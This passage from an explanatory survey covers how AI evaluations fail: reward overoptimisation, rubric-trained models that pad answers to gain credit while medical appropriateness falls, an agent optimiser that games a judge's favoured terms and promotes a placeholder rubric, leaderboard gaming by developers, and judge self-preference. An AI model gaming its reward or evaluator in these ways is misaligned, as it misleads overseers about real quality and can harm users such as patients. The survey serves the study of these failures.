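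Larger proxy models and more training data made the decline smaller. Surprisingly, larger language models did not overoptimise more, although the researchers compared only two sizes. They attribute the early gap between proxy and gold reward partly to regressional error and the later decline mainly to the extremal form, since normally distributed error alone can't produce a decline. However, the gold reward also comes from a model, so the experiment can't show how far that reward would diverge from what people want.

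Later researchers found the same rise and fall in methods that train on preferences directly, without a separate reward model, and reduced the damage by combining several reward models. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, review this work and add something that Gao and colleagues had not managed to express as a law, the effect of the amount of preference data. If the proxy learns from M comparisons and K is the limit on the divergence, the achievable gain in gold reward is roughly proportional to

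√min(ln M, K)

Once K exceeds ln M, more optimisation can't add anything and may do harm. More data raises this limit, but only slowly. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million would raise the best achievable gain by about 41%. Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of up to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. It explained 97–99% of the variation. Their theory treats the qualities of possible answers as independent normal draws, so it is better at describing how much there is to gain than how a model finds a judge's weak spots.

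### Training on rubric scores

A rubric seems safer to optimise than a reward model because people can read every criterion. In two experiments from 2026, researchers trained models on rubric scores and checked the results by other measures.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on medical and scientific questions. In some runs the judge was GPT-4o-mini, which often misapplied the rubric, and in others it was the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B. Three leading models from different companies then applied the same rubrics to the same answers. Every 25 training steps, the researchers calculated what share of the credit Qwen had newly earned from the judge was rejected by all three models.

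With the weak judge, that share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. By the end, the checkers judged that most of what the model was learning to get credit for was missing from its answers. The most common mistake, a third of the total, was accepting an answer that met only one part of a multi-part criterion. With the strong judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and did not grow.

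A better judge solved only part of the problem. The three checkers preferred the model trained with the strong judge on 85.8% of medical questions when they compared answers using the rubric, but they preferred the original model on 78.4% when they compared answers without it. On a 1-to-7 scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

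The rubrics help explain why, because about 90% of their weight was on things an answer should contain and under 9% was on errors to avoid or claims the judge had to verify. The trained model met 42.5% of the criteria for what to include, up from 27.6%, but slightly fewer of those for errors and verified claims. Writing more could therefore raise the score whether or not the additions were correct. The checkers without a rubric might undervalue completeness, but that wouldn't explain the loss of factual correctness.

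*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested whether the aggregation rule was partly responsible. The researchers trained another small model, Qwen3-4B, on medical rubrics and measured its coverage and appropriateness. Coverage was its score on HealthBench's ordinary rubrics, the kind of score that training was meant to raise. Appropriateness was its score on physician-written criteria kept out of training, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly.

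| Reward used in training | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum of the criteria | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, with half the maximum answer length | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria in groups, with credit only for complete groups | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, with one overall mark from the judge | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Groups rewritten, each with a condition that cancels its credit | 35.0 | 36.8 |

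Training on the weighted sum raised coverage by 5.5 points and cut appropriateness by more than half. In reply to "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria. Shortening the answers hardly helped, but requiring criteria to be met together, with their wording unchanged, recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness.

The researchers found the incentive before any training by editing the original model's answers. Naming an extra rubric item without discussing it raised the weighted-sum reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. An answer could therefore more than make up for a serious omission by naming extra items, just as headings outweighed the right capital in the earlier example. When a criterion counts only if every criterion in its group is met, an isolated mention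 adds almost nothing to the reward.

Even so, no reward in the table restored appropriateness to its original level. Credit still added up across groups, so longer answers still earned more reward. A language model measured appropriateness, so the size of the fall is less certain than its direction. Both judges that compared medical answers without a rubric support that direction, as one preferred the original model in 66% of pairs and the other in 94%.

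### Choosing the best of several answers

A weak judge can waste effort even without training. Many systems generate several answers to a request and deliver the one that a judge scores highest. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) measured how well this works on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers. Each prompt had four candidate answers with reference scores, and GPT-5 scored them from 0 to 100.

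The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, which many developers would find acceptable. But picking the answer it scored highest gave only 21.0% of the improvement over a random pick that perfect selection would have given. The judge chose the best answer 31.6% of the time.

Most of the correlation came from differences between prompts. Some prompts got good answers from every candidate and others got poor ones, and the judge's scores reflected this. But a system choosing among answers to one prompt depends on how well the judge ranks those answers, and within prompts the correlation was only 0.27.

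The regressional formula predicts how much quality is lost by selecting on the score. Among n candidates, the top score lies on average c standard deviations of M above the mean, where c depends only on n. Multiplying that distance by β gives the expected gain in quality, which simplifies to c·r·SD(Q), where r is the correlation between score and quality. Perfect selection would gain c·SD(Q), so a judge should achieve a fraction r of the possible gain, provided that r is measured among candidates for the same prompt.

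Landesberg's comparison of five judges on 500 prompts fits this prediction to within six percentage points.

| Judge | Correlation across all answers | Correlation within prompts | Share of possible gain captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

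In the main experiment, GPT-5 captured somewhat less than the predicted 27%, probably because it gave two answers the same score in about two thirds of comparisons, so the system often had to pick at random. When Landesberg asked it to compare two answers directly, ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9% and the share captured rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. In a stricter test with four candidates and a full set of pairwise comparisons, however, direct comparison did worse than separate scores.

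The choice of candidates can also make a judge look better than it is. When Landesberg added deliberately bad answers, the overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82, although the judge was no better at choosing between good ones. The reference scores are themselves proxies. The study also did not train any models, so it shows how much a judge misses in one round of selection, but not what would happen under repeated optimisation.

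### A judge inside a self-improving agent

Wahi's study of repeated optimisation covers several months of running agents for contract review, legal compliance and software quality assessment. One language model rewrote an agent's instructions, another judged the results, and the system kept the versions that scored best.

On one compliance task, the optimiser found that the judge favoured certain terms and told the agent to use them in every explanation. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent identified violations no more precisely than before. In another case, a software bug had labelled a contract as compliant although it lacked required tax clauses. The optimiser deleted the agent's correct tax rules because they contradicted the label. In an ordinary evaluation, the bad label would have caused one wrong result, but here it made the agent worse.

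Wahi also tried to improve a judge that rated 54 software repositories from 1 to 5. An early version of this system replaced the judge's rubric with a placeholder. The scoring program could then no longer read the judge's output, so it gave every repository a 3. Since many reference ratings were near 3, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system promoted the placeholder as its best version.

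A later attempt took six rounds. The table shows the share of repositories, and the number out of 54, on which the judge's rating exactly matched the reference rating.

| Round | Change to the judge's instructions | Exact agreement | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original rubric | 46.3% (25) | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions to reduce leniency | 44.4% (24) | 0.69 |
| 3 | Maximum scores for code with one kind of memory leak | 46.3% (25) | 0.69 |
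| 4 | Step-by-step checks | 44.4% (24) | 0.65 |
| 5 | Maximum scores for another kind of leak | 42.6% (23) | 0.72 |
| 6 | Reasons before the score instead of after it | 51.9% (28) | 0.57 |

Wahi concludes that rewriting a rubric has little effect, while making the judge give its reasons before its score helps because the judge can no longer pick a score and then justify it. That is plausible, but the evidence is weak. Round 6 matched the reference on only three more repositories than the original rubric did, and each figure comes from a single run. The reference ratings for 39 of the 54 repositories also came from a language model that Wahi had adjusted to agree with human experts. The results are stronger evidence for the first conclusion, since four reasonable revisions in a row produced no clear improvement.

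### How long optimisation keeps helping

Despite these failures, training on a proxy can still improve a model. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold reward rose before it fell, so a developer who stopped near the peak would have had a better model than at the start. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* compared responses to 200 prompts per subject and found that the same weighted-sum reward cut appropriateness by 28.9 points in medicine but raised it by 16.0 in writing. Two judges without a rubric preferred the trained writing model in at least 98% of pairs. The researchers don't know why writing improved, but suggest the model may have worked the extra material into its text instead of appending it.

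Judge accuracy also affects how long the gains last. In the medical runs by Mahmoud and colleagues, the model trained with the weak judge reached its best HealthBench score at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with the strong judge was still improving at the last check. This result is encouraging but not decisive, because about 76% of the weight in HealthBench's rubrics is also on things an answer should contain. A model that learned to write long, inclusive answers could do well both in training and on HealthBench.

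Wahi reports one case in which the gains appear to have been real. An optimised agent improved by 11.1 percentage points on 81 contract cases used for optimisation and by 10.5 points on 19 that the optimiser never saw. The similarity is weak evidence because 10.5% of 19 is only two cases, but the unseen cases gave no sign that the agent had only learned the ones used for optimisation.

All of these experiments were designed to look for failures, and the training experiments used small models, so they can't establish how often ordinary training runs go wrong. Using larger models is unlikely to remove the problem by itself, because Mahmoud and colleagues found the same growth in mistaken credit with models of 14 and 32 billion parameters.

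Developers can't tell when to stop training from the score they are optimising. In the runs with the weak judge, that score was still at or near its highest point at the end, long after the checkers' scores had levelled off. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes scoring the model every 20 steps with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another company. A constant bias in either judge doesn't change the gap between their scores, so the warning sign is a growing gap. But a second judge can miss the same errors as the first. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) found that models trained against a judge without reference answers made errors that judges from other model families also missed.

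Mahmoud and colleagues also tried a signal that needs no second judge. They had the evaluated model write answers with the rubric in front of it, then measured how much less likely it was to write the same answers without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the model learns to follow the rubric without seeing it. In all four main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 training steps of the checkers' highest score. A developer could therefore have used it to decide roughly when to stop training, although it can't detect a flaw in the rubric itself.

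## Competing for leaderboard rank

A high rank on a public leaderboard brings attention and customers, and developers can climb the rankings without making their models correspondingly better. The best-documented examples come from Chatbot Arena, which opened in 2023 and is now called Arena. A visitor to the site types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site uses the Bradley–Terry statistical model to convert the votes into scores on a scale like that of Elo ratings.

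### Testing many variants and publishing the best

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed about two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. It found that some developers tested many unnamed variants of a model at once and published a score only for the one they released. In the first three months of 2025, Meta had 27 private variants on the main leaderboard, Google had 10, and academic labs had none. Most of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the site, so they had an interest in the result.

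The top variant's lead is partly luck, and entirely luck if the variants are equally good. Suppose a developer submits n identical copies of a model, and each wins about half of its 1,000 votes. The standard error of each win rate is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000), or 1.6 percentage points, which is about 11 Elo points. On average, the highest of the n win rates will be c standard errors above the true rate, where c is the value in the table for that n.

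| Copies tested | c | Expected inflation, 1,000 votes each | Expected inflation, 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 points | 0 points |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 points | 14 points |

With as many variants as Meta had, a developer could therefore expect to publish a score 22 points too high without having improved anything.

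Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model to the live leaderboard. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points, so chance could easily produce a gap of 17. They also submitted two variants of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. Chance is less likely to explain that gap, so a developer who published the higher-scoring variant would probably have been choosing the one voters really preferred.

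The paper's simulated gains are less reliable. Its summary of findings lists a gain of about 100 points from testing ten variants, but its main text lists only about 50 from testing 20. Arena pointed out in its reply that these figures depend on how much the simulated variants differ, which the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. Arena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The table gives 14 points for that case, so Arena's estimate is plausible for the part of the gain that comes from luck.

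Arena also argued that luck affects a score less as new votes come in. If the highest-scoring of 27 copies received 2,000 more votes and the site pooled them with the first 1,000, the expected inflation would fall from 22 points to about 7. If the site used only the new votes, the expected inflation would disappear. But a developer who announces a model with its early score gets the publicity before the score is corrected.

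### Llama 4 and the rules that followed

In early April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick rose to second place on the leaderboard, which puzzled some users who did not find it that good. The ranked model was an "experimental" version, different from the one people could download. Willison (2025) quotes the site as saying that Meta should have made it clearer that this version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The site released more than 2,000 of the model's contests for inspection and added the downloadable version as a separate entry.

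The mistake was to credit the experimental version's score to a different model. More votes wouldn't have corrected this, because the experimental version may well have deserved its score.

The site has since tightened its rules. Under LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* of May 2025, if more than ten variants were in testing at once before a model's release, its score stayed "provisional" until it had 2,000 new votes. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records a broader rule from September 2025, which labels the score of any model tested anonymously before release as "preliminary" until it has enough new votes. By April 2026, according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a developer who wanted a score before a model's full release had to confirm in writing that the tested model was identical to the one it would release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest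 it.

These rules directly address the Llama 4 problem and reduce the effect of luck, but developers may still test several variants and receive the results privately. Singh and colleagues had asked the site to publish every score and set a public limit on private variants, suggesting three at a time.

### Access to the voters' prompts

When a developer's model competes, the developer also sees what the visitor asked. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of the site's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. Another 8.9% went to 41 fully open-source models, whose developers release more than the weights. Arena objected that open models had a share of 40.9%. The two open categories add up to 38.6%, so the two sides' figures are close when they use the same definition of "open". Arena says it shows the best models more often to give visitors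 a better experience.

The data are valuable because some prompts recur. Of the prompts Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. To see how much a developer could gain, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model with different shares of Arena data. They compared each copy's answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site, using GPT-4o as the judge.

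| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled while MMLU accuracy fell slightly. Arena replied that ArenaHard uses a fixed set of prompts and a language model as judge, so the experiment doesn't measure a gain on the live leaderboard. The objection is fair because, although ArenaHard rankings have a 98.6% correlation with rankings from human votes, the correlation may be weaker for models trained on this kind of data. The experiment is better evidence that such training teaches a model what the site's visitors ask for. That could still be an improvement for people with similar requests. The site's operators, quoted by The Decoder, called optimising for millions of people's preferences "a positive thing".

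### Training on the test's questions

On a test with fixed questions, a developer can go further and train on the questions. This often happens by accident, because test questions circulate online and end up in training data, a problem known as contamination. If a model would answer a fraction *a* of the questions correctly without memorisation, and it has memorised the answers to a random fraction *m*, its expected score is *a* + *m*(1 − *a*). Memorising a tenth of the answers would raise a score from 60% to 64%.

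Finding test questions in the training data doesn't prove that the model memorised them. *The Contamination Paradox* explains why leaked questions sometimes have a large effect and sometimes almost none. How much of a test a model memorises depends on whether it has enough parameters to do so and how much memorising reduces its training loss. Leading developers often train a model on far more text than is usual for its size, and leaked questions can then have a negligible effect.

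Outsiders usually can't check how much a model's training data overlaps with its test data. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) report in *Position* that most language models have no public figures on this overlap, and that third parties can't measure it without the training data. Some developers examine it themselves. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes checking 1,535 training tasks against 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks for shared passages, near-duplicates and tasks with the same meaning.

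### Training for the test's format

Developers can train a model on the kind of task a test sets without showing it any of the test questions. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) show that this distorts comparisons, though they don't consider it cheating. They studied 56 models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. With the same amount of training compute, models from after November 2023 beat older ones by about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics.

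The researchers then trained every model on the same material, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests or 600,000 mathematics problems. The older models improved much more than the newer ones, and both gaps shrank to about half a point. The newer models had probably already been trained on similar material.

The researchers changed how they asked the questions to find out whether the newer models had memorised MMLU instead. In the "cloze" format, the prompt doesn't list the options, and the model's answer is whichever option it gives the highest probability as a continuation of the question. The table shows the newer models' lead in percentage points on MMLU and two other tests, ARC (school science) and HellaSwag (common sense).

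| Test | Cloze | Multiple choice | Multiple choice after equal preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.8 | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| ARC | 0.1 | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 11.4 | 0.9 |

The newer models led only when they had to choose from a list of answers. If they had memorised the answers or known more, they should have led in the cloze format too. Most of the apparent progress on MMLU was therefore improvement at answering multiple-choice questions.

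Before the models received the same training, Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 looked clearly better than Meta's Llama 2, and the older Pythia models did no better than chance. Afterward, all three families scored about the same for a given amount of computing power. Across all the models, the improvement since November 2023 in scores for a given amount of computing power shrank to about a sixth of its original size.

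The newer models may still have been better. Solving mathematics problems is useful in itself, and customers use a model as released, without first training it on six hundred thousand practice problems. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also note that Llama 3 8B closely matched Llama 2 70B, which took a similar amount of computing power to train but costs far more to run. Equal preparation is more useful for comparing how well developers build models than for deciding which finished model to use. It also requires training every model in the comparison, which outsiders can rarely do with closed models.

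Prompt format can affect scores as much as answer format. *A single character can make or break your LLM evals* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested 30 characters, such as commas and hash signs, as separators between the worked examples that come before each question. For three small models, changing only this character moved MMLU scores by 18 to 29 percentage points, and the choice of character could put any of the three first. A developer that runs its own tests could therefore gain a lead by choosing a favorable character, and one that knows which character an outside tester uses could train its model for it. Stating in the prompt which character separates the examples made the models less sensitive to the choice.

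### Writing for the voters' tastes

People who vote on answers may also reward length and formatting. Arena's remedy is to estimate how much these features affect the votes and remove their effect from the scores. Arena adds four features to the Bradley–Terry model: the answer's length and its numbers of headings, bold phrases and lists. If P is the probability that model A beats model B, the model is

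ln(P / (1 − P)) = θ_A − θ_B + γ₁d₁ + γ₂d₂ + γ₃d₃ + γ₄d₄

Here θ is each model's strength, each d is the difference between the two answers on one feature, and each γ is that feature's estimated effect on the vote. Suppose two models are equally good, but one wins 56% of the votes because it writes longer answers. Without the adjustment, that model would lead by about 42 points. With an accurate estimate of the effect of length, the two models would have the same score, and an update that only made answers longer would not raise a model's score.

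When LMSYS (2024), the research group behind the site, introduced the adjustment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved into a tie for first place on difficult prompts and Llama 3.1 405B climbed to third. The Llama 4 episode prompted a further analysis, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, which also adjusted for emoji and emotional tone. The experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick and xAI's Grok 3 dropped in rank, while Claude 3.7 rose. Scale AI's rival leaderboard also adjusts for how long an answer takes to load, according to the company's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report*.

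An adjustment corrects only for the features its designer measures, so a developer can exploit others, such as flattery. Like the length adjustment for HealthBench, it can also penalise useful detail, because part of the estimated effect of length may be the benefit of thoroughness. The right adjustment can differ between uses. In August 2025, Arena stopped adjusting its web search leaderboard for style by default because style affected votes there differently.

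### How many tests a developer would have to rig

On a benchmark that combines many tests, the aggregation rule determines how much cheating it takes to reach the top. Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, treat the problem as bribery in an election where the tests are the voters. A developer "bribes" a test by training on its questions, which moves the developer's model to the top of that test's ranking and leaves the order of the other models unchanged. They measure robustness by the smallest number of tests the developer must bribe to put its model first overall.

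Suppose a leaderboard ranks models by their average score on 24 tests. The leader scores 70% on each test and a developer's model scores 60%, so the model is 240 percentage points behind in total. If training on a test raises the model's score there to 100%, it gains 40 points per test, and the developer can tie the leader by training on six tests.

The researchers did this calculation, and its equivalents for other rules, for every model in two benchmarks. They assumed that a model trained on a test would score perfectly on it. The table shows the median number of tests a model needed.

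| Aggregation rule | MMLU (22 models, 57 subjects) | BIG-Bench Hard (4,507 models, 24 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 16 (28%) | 13 (54%) |
| Median score | 23 (40%) | 12 (50%) |
| Pairwise majority | 29 (51%) | 12 (50%) |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 (78%) | 22 (92%) |

Mean win rate was the hardest rule to rig on both benchmarks. A perfect score can raise an average a lot, but the margin of each win doesn't affect the win rate.

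However, the advantage depends on assuming a perfect score. If training raised the model in the example to only 71% on each bribed test, just above the leader, each bribe would gain 11 points and the developer would need 22 tests instead of six. The win rates would not change, because the model would still come first on each bribed test. The study may therefore exaggerate how much easier an average is to rig.

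The medians also describe typical models, most of which are far from the top, while the developers with the most to gain from cheating are already near it. On BIG-Bench Hard, bribing at most five tasks was enough for 0.98% of models under the mean, 0.49% under mean win rate and 0.33% under pairwise majority. By this measure, pairwise majority was the hardest to rig. A designer who chooses mean win rate because it resists rigging must also accept that adding new models can change the order of existing ones. Gordienko and colleagues note that HELM replaced mean win rate with the mean score in 2025 partly for this reason.

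### Learning from the scores of a hidden test

Keeping the questions secret prevents a developer from training on them, but it can still learn a little about the answers from each published score. Suppose a hidden test has 1,000 yes/no questions. A developer submits 1,000 sets of random answers, keeps the roughly 500 that score above 50%, and then submits the most common answer to each question among those sets. Each set is right only slightly more than half the time, but taking the majority answer combines their small advantages. The final submission would score about 71% on the test and 50% on new questions.

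In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) designed a leaderboard to withstand this kind of attack. The Ladder publishes a new score only if a submission beats the participant's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the old score. If the margin were three points and a developer's best random submission had scored 51%, new submissions scoring 48% and 52% would both show 51%, so the developer couldn't tell which answers to keep. Separate accounts weaken this protection because each has its own previous best. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of test questions needed to guarantee a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds.

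The Ladder may also explain why reusing tests has usually caused little trouble in practice. If researchers respond only to clear improvements over the best result so far, they learn little more than the Ladder would have revealed. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) cites an analysis of more than 100 competitions that found little sign of severe overfitting. But the paper shows that this protection can fail when a benchmark reports several criteria, because many more submissions can then be the best on at least one of them.

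Suppose developers make k submissions. If the number of criteria is fixed, the number of test questions needed for reliable results grows like ln k, so it doubles when submissions rise from 100 to 10,000. If the number of criteria grows in proportion to ln k, the number of questions needed can grow like √k, a tenfold increase over the same range.

Allouah and Duchi also attacked saved results from four benchmarks. They built thousands of "routers", each of which sent every question at random to one of the same two existing models. A final router then sent each question to the model that most of the successful routers had chosen. In one version, the leaderboard published only new records for the overall score. In the other, it published a router's score on each task unless an earlier submission had done at least as well on every task and better on at least one. The table shows how often the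 final router came first on the reused questions but not on a separate set.

| Benchmark | Only overall records published | Task scores published |
|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 56.0% | 93.2% |
| LiveBench | 76.0% | 88.4% |
| HELM Lite | 0.8% | 99.2% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 61.2% | 100% |
| Average | 48.5% | 95.2% |

The final router did not come first on the separate questions in any of the 250 trials per benchmark. These attacks used 2,048 submissions on LiveBench and 32,768 on each of the others, far more than a developer would normally make. Allouah and Duchi do not establish how often the problem arises in ordinary development. Still, the result complicates the case for publishing component scores, because those scores also give developers more information to fit.

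Requiring a larger margin of improvement reduces false winners. On HELM Capabilities, requiring more than half a percentage point cut their rate from 93.2% to 66.8% with task scores and from 56.0% to 8.4% with overall records only. But a margin that is too large hides real improvements.

### What the defences cost

Replacing the questions regularly removes the benefit of memorising the old ones or fitting answers to their scores. LiveBench does this, though the attack on it shows that a developer could still overfit between replacements. Developers can also still practise the format, and new questions make it harder to compare this year's scores with last year's.

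Private questions protect against deliberate training on the test, but they rarely stay completely private. To test a closed model, the tester has to send the questions to the developer's servers, so secrecy depends on the developer not keeping or using them.

Private tests also prevent anyone outside the testing organisation from finding a wrong answer key or noticing that a test of bias mainly measures reading comprehension. Readers can inspect AA-Briefcase's public sample, for example, but not the tasks that determine the score.

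The same applies to votes. Singh and colleagues could audit Chatbot Arena largely because the site had released data on most of the contests they studied. In May 2025, LMArena promised to share all the votes behind its public leaderboard from July, so that anyone could reproduce it. In its April 2026 policy, it promises only "a fraction of the data", which it maintains is enough for an audit. A designer can restore some scrutiny by publishing questions and results after retiring them, when developers can no longer gain from training on them.

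## When the judging model is related to the model it judges

On many tests with open-ended answers, the judge scores its own answers or those of a related model. Self-preference is a judge's tendency to score its own answers higher than their quality warrants. Same-family preference is a judge's tendency to do the same for answers from other models from its developer or model line. Either could make an update look better or worse depending on which model scored it.

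Both are hard to measure because a judge that favours its own answers may be right that they are better. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models rank each other's answers to medical questions without knowing which model wrote them. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of the competing ones. But the panel as a whole also ranked Opus first by a wide margin, so most of those judgements may have been right.

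A judge can appear to favour its own answers while rating them lower than unrelated judges do. In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3.1 70B compare their own answers with each other's. Qwen gave its own answers a win rate of 52.3%, while Llama gave Qwen's answers 50.0%. Three models unrelated to either judged the same pairs, and their combined judgments gave Qwen's answers a win rate of 54.5%.

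### Comparing judges instead of answers

Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, show algebraically why the most obvious measure fails. They had models from four families judge pairs of answers, with one point for a win and half a point for a tie. Let P(j, c) be the average score that judge family j gives to answers from family c. These averages form a table with a row for each judge and a column for each author, and each entry can be written as

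P(j, c) = 0.5 + b_c + γ_jc

Here b_c is the general strength of family c's answers, and γ_jc is the extra support they get from judge j. The strengths add up to zero, and so do the γ terms in every row and every column. The formula needs no term for lenient judges, because each comparison splits exactly one point between two answers.

The obvious measure stays within a row. It takes the score that judge f gives its own family and subtracts the average score it gives the other three. Since the other three strengths add up to −b_f, and the other three γ terms to −γ_ff, the difference is

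4/3 × (b_f + γ_ff)

A family that writes strong answers therefore looks biased even if γ_ff is zero.

The better measure stays within a column. It takes the score that family f's answers get from their own family's judge and subtracts the average score that the same answers get from the other three judges. The strength b_f cancels, which leaves

4/3 × γ_ff

The table applies both measures to the study's results, in percentage points.

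| Family | Score from its own judge | Score from the other judges | Row measure | Column measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0 | 54.4 | 16.0 | 7.6 |
| Gemma 2 | 54.3 | 45.9 | 5.7 | 8.4 |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2 | 50.9 | 5.6 | 3.4 |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7 | 42.1 | −0.4 | 7.6 |

Qwen is heavily biased and Yi isn't biased at all by the row measure, but they are equally biased by the column measure. The row measure correlated at 0.95 with the strength of the families' answers, compared with −0.24 for the column measure. Four families are too few for the exact correlations to mean much, but the algebra shows that the row measure must partly reflect strength.

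### The results from four families

The study used 194 prompts, six pairings of the four families, both orders of presentation and four judges, giving 9,312 judgments. No judge scored its own answers, so the results measure only same-family preference. On average, answers scored 6.7 percentage points higher with their own family's judge than with the other judges, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 8.4.

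Adjusting for answer length, similarity of style and estimated quality didn't reduce the effect. Two people also compared 400 pairs of answers without knowing which models had written them. Adjusting for the verdicts they agreed on made no difference, but they agreed on only about two thirds of the pairs, so this check could miss small differences in quality.

The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. Awuni and colleagues repeated the analysis in 72 ways, and the estimate was always positive but ranged from 3.9 to 23.1 points.

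Position bias, a tendency to favour whichever answer comes first or second, makes the size of any same-family preference harder to estimate. In 55.4% of pairs, the judge picked a different winner after the answers swapped places. A judge that picks its preferred answer with probability p each time, regardless of order, will contradict itself with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 50%. Gemma contradicted itself on 78.8% of pairs, so the order must often have affected its choice. The study counts such contradictions as ties, which cancels position bias but also hides any same-family preference in those pairs.

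Awuni and colleagues also measured how often the choice of judges changed the winner. When one judge on a panel shared a family with one of the two models, its verdict differed from that of a balanced panel of all four families in 18.5% of comparisons. Same-family preference probably accounts for only part of this, because judges also vary in their random errors and in how much the order of the answers influences them. A panel of Gemma alone differed from the balanced panel in 58.3% of comparisons, largely because Gemma often picked the first answer.

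### Do judges favour text they find predictable?

A language model assigns a probability to each successive token of a text, so researchers can measure how predictable an answer is to the judging model. In the four-family study, the average log-probability per token was −0.69 for answers from the judge's own family and −1.38 for answers from other families. Since e^0.69 is about 2, the judges assigned about twice the probability per token, on average, to their own family's text.

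According to the familiarity account, judges favour text that is predictable to them, whoever wrote it, and text from their own model family happens to be predictable. Sharing a family with the judge raised an answer's odds of winning by about 35% before adjusting for predictability and by about 12% after.

This doesn't mean that familiarity causes 61% of the effect, because an answer may be predictable when it is clear and conventional, which a judge could rightly reward. The researchers also measured predictability only over the first 400 characters of each answer. A better test would vary an answer's predictability while keeping its quality the same.

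Chen and colleagues came close to such a test when they had another model rewrite both answers in the same style. Before the rewriting, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which had not been trained as an assistant, gave its own answers a win rate 18.7 points higher than the unrelated judges did. After the rewriting, the gap was 7.2 points. The rewriting hardly changed the answers' meaning, so style probably accounts for part of the preference.

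Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, found weaker support for the familiarity account. In their data, self-preference was more closely related to answer length and to the judge's ability to recognise its own output than to predictability. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) describes the cause as still contested. The familiarity and self-recognition explanations may overlap, since a model might recognise its own text because the text is predictable to it.

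If familiarity is even part of the cause, an update could raise a model's score by making it write more like the judge. Pombal and colleagues cite earlier evidence that a judge favours models trained on text it generated. A developer who uses a popular judge to produce training data could gain this advantage unintentionally.

### Eight models judging medical answers

Ansari and colleagues tested newer models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen. Every model answered 620 questions that practising US physicians had submitted to a clinical search service. Every model then ranked all eight answers to each question. The answers appeared in random order, without the names of the models that wrote them.

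For their main measure, they took the average place the other seven judges gave each answer, where 1 is the best, and subtracted the place given by the model that wrote it. On average, judges placed their own answers 1.22 places higher than the other judges did. The first two columns of figures below follow from the study's published averages.

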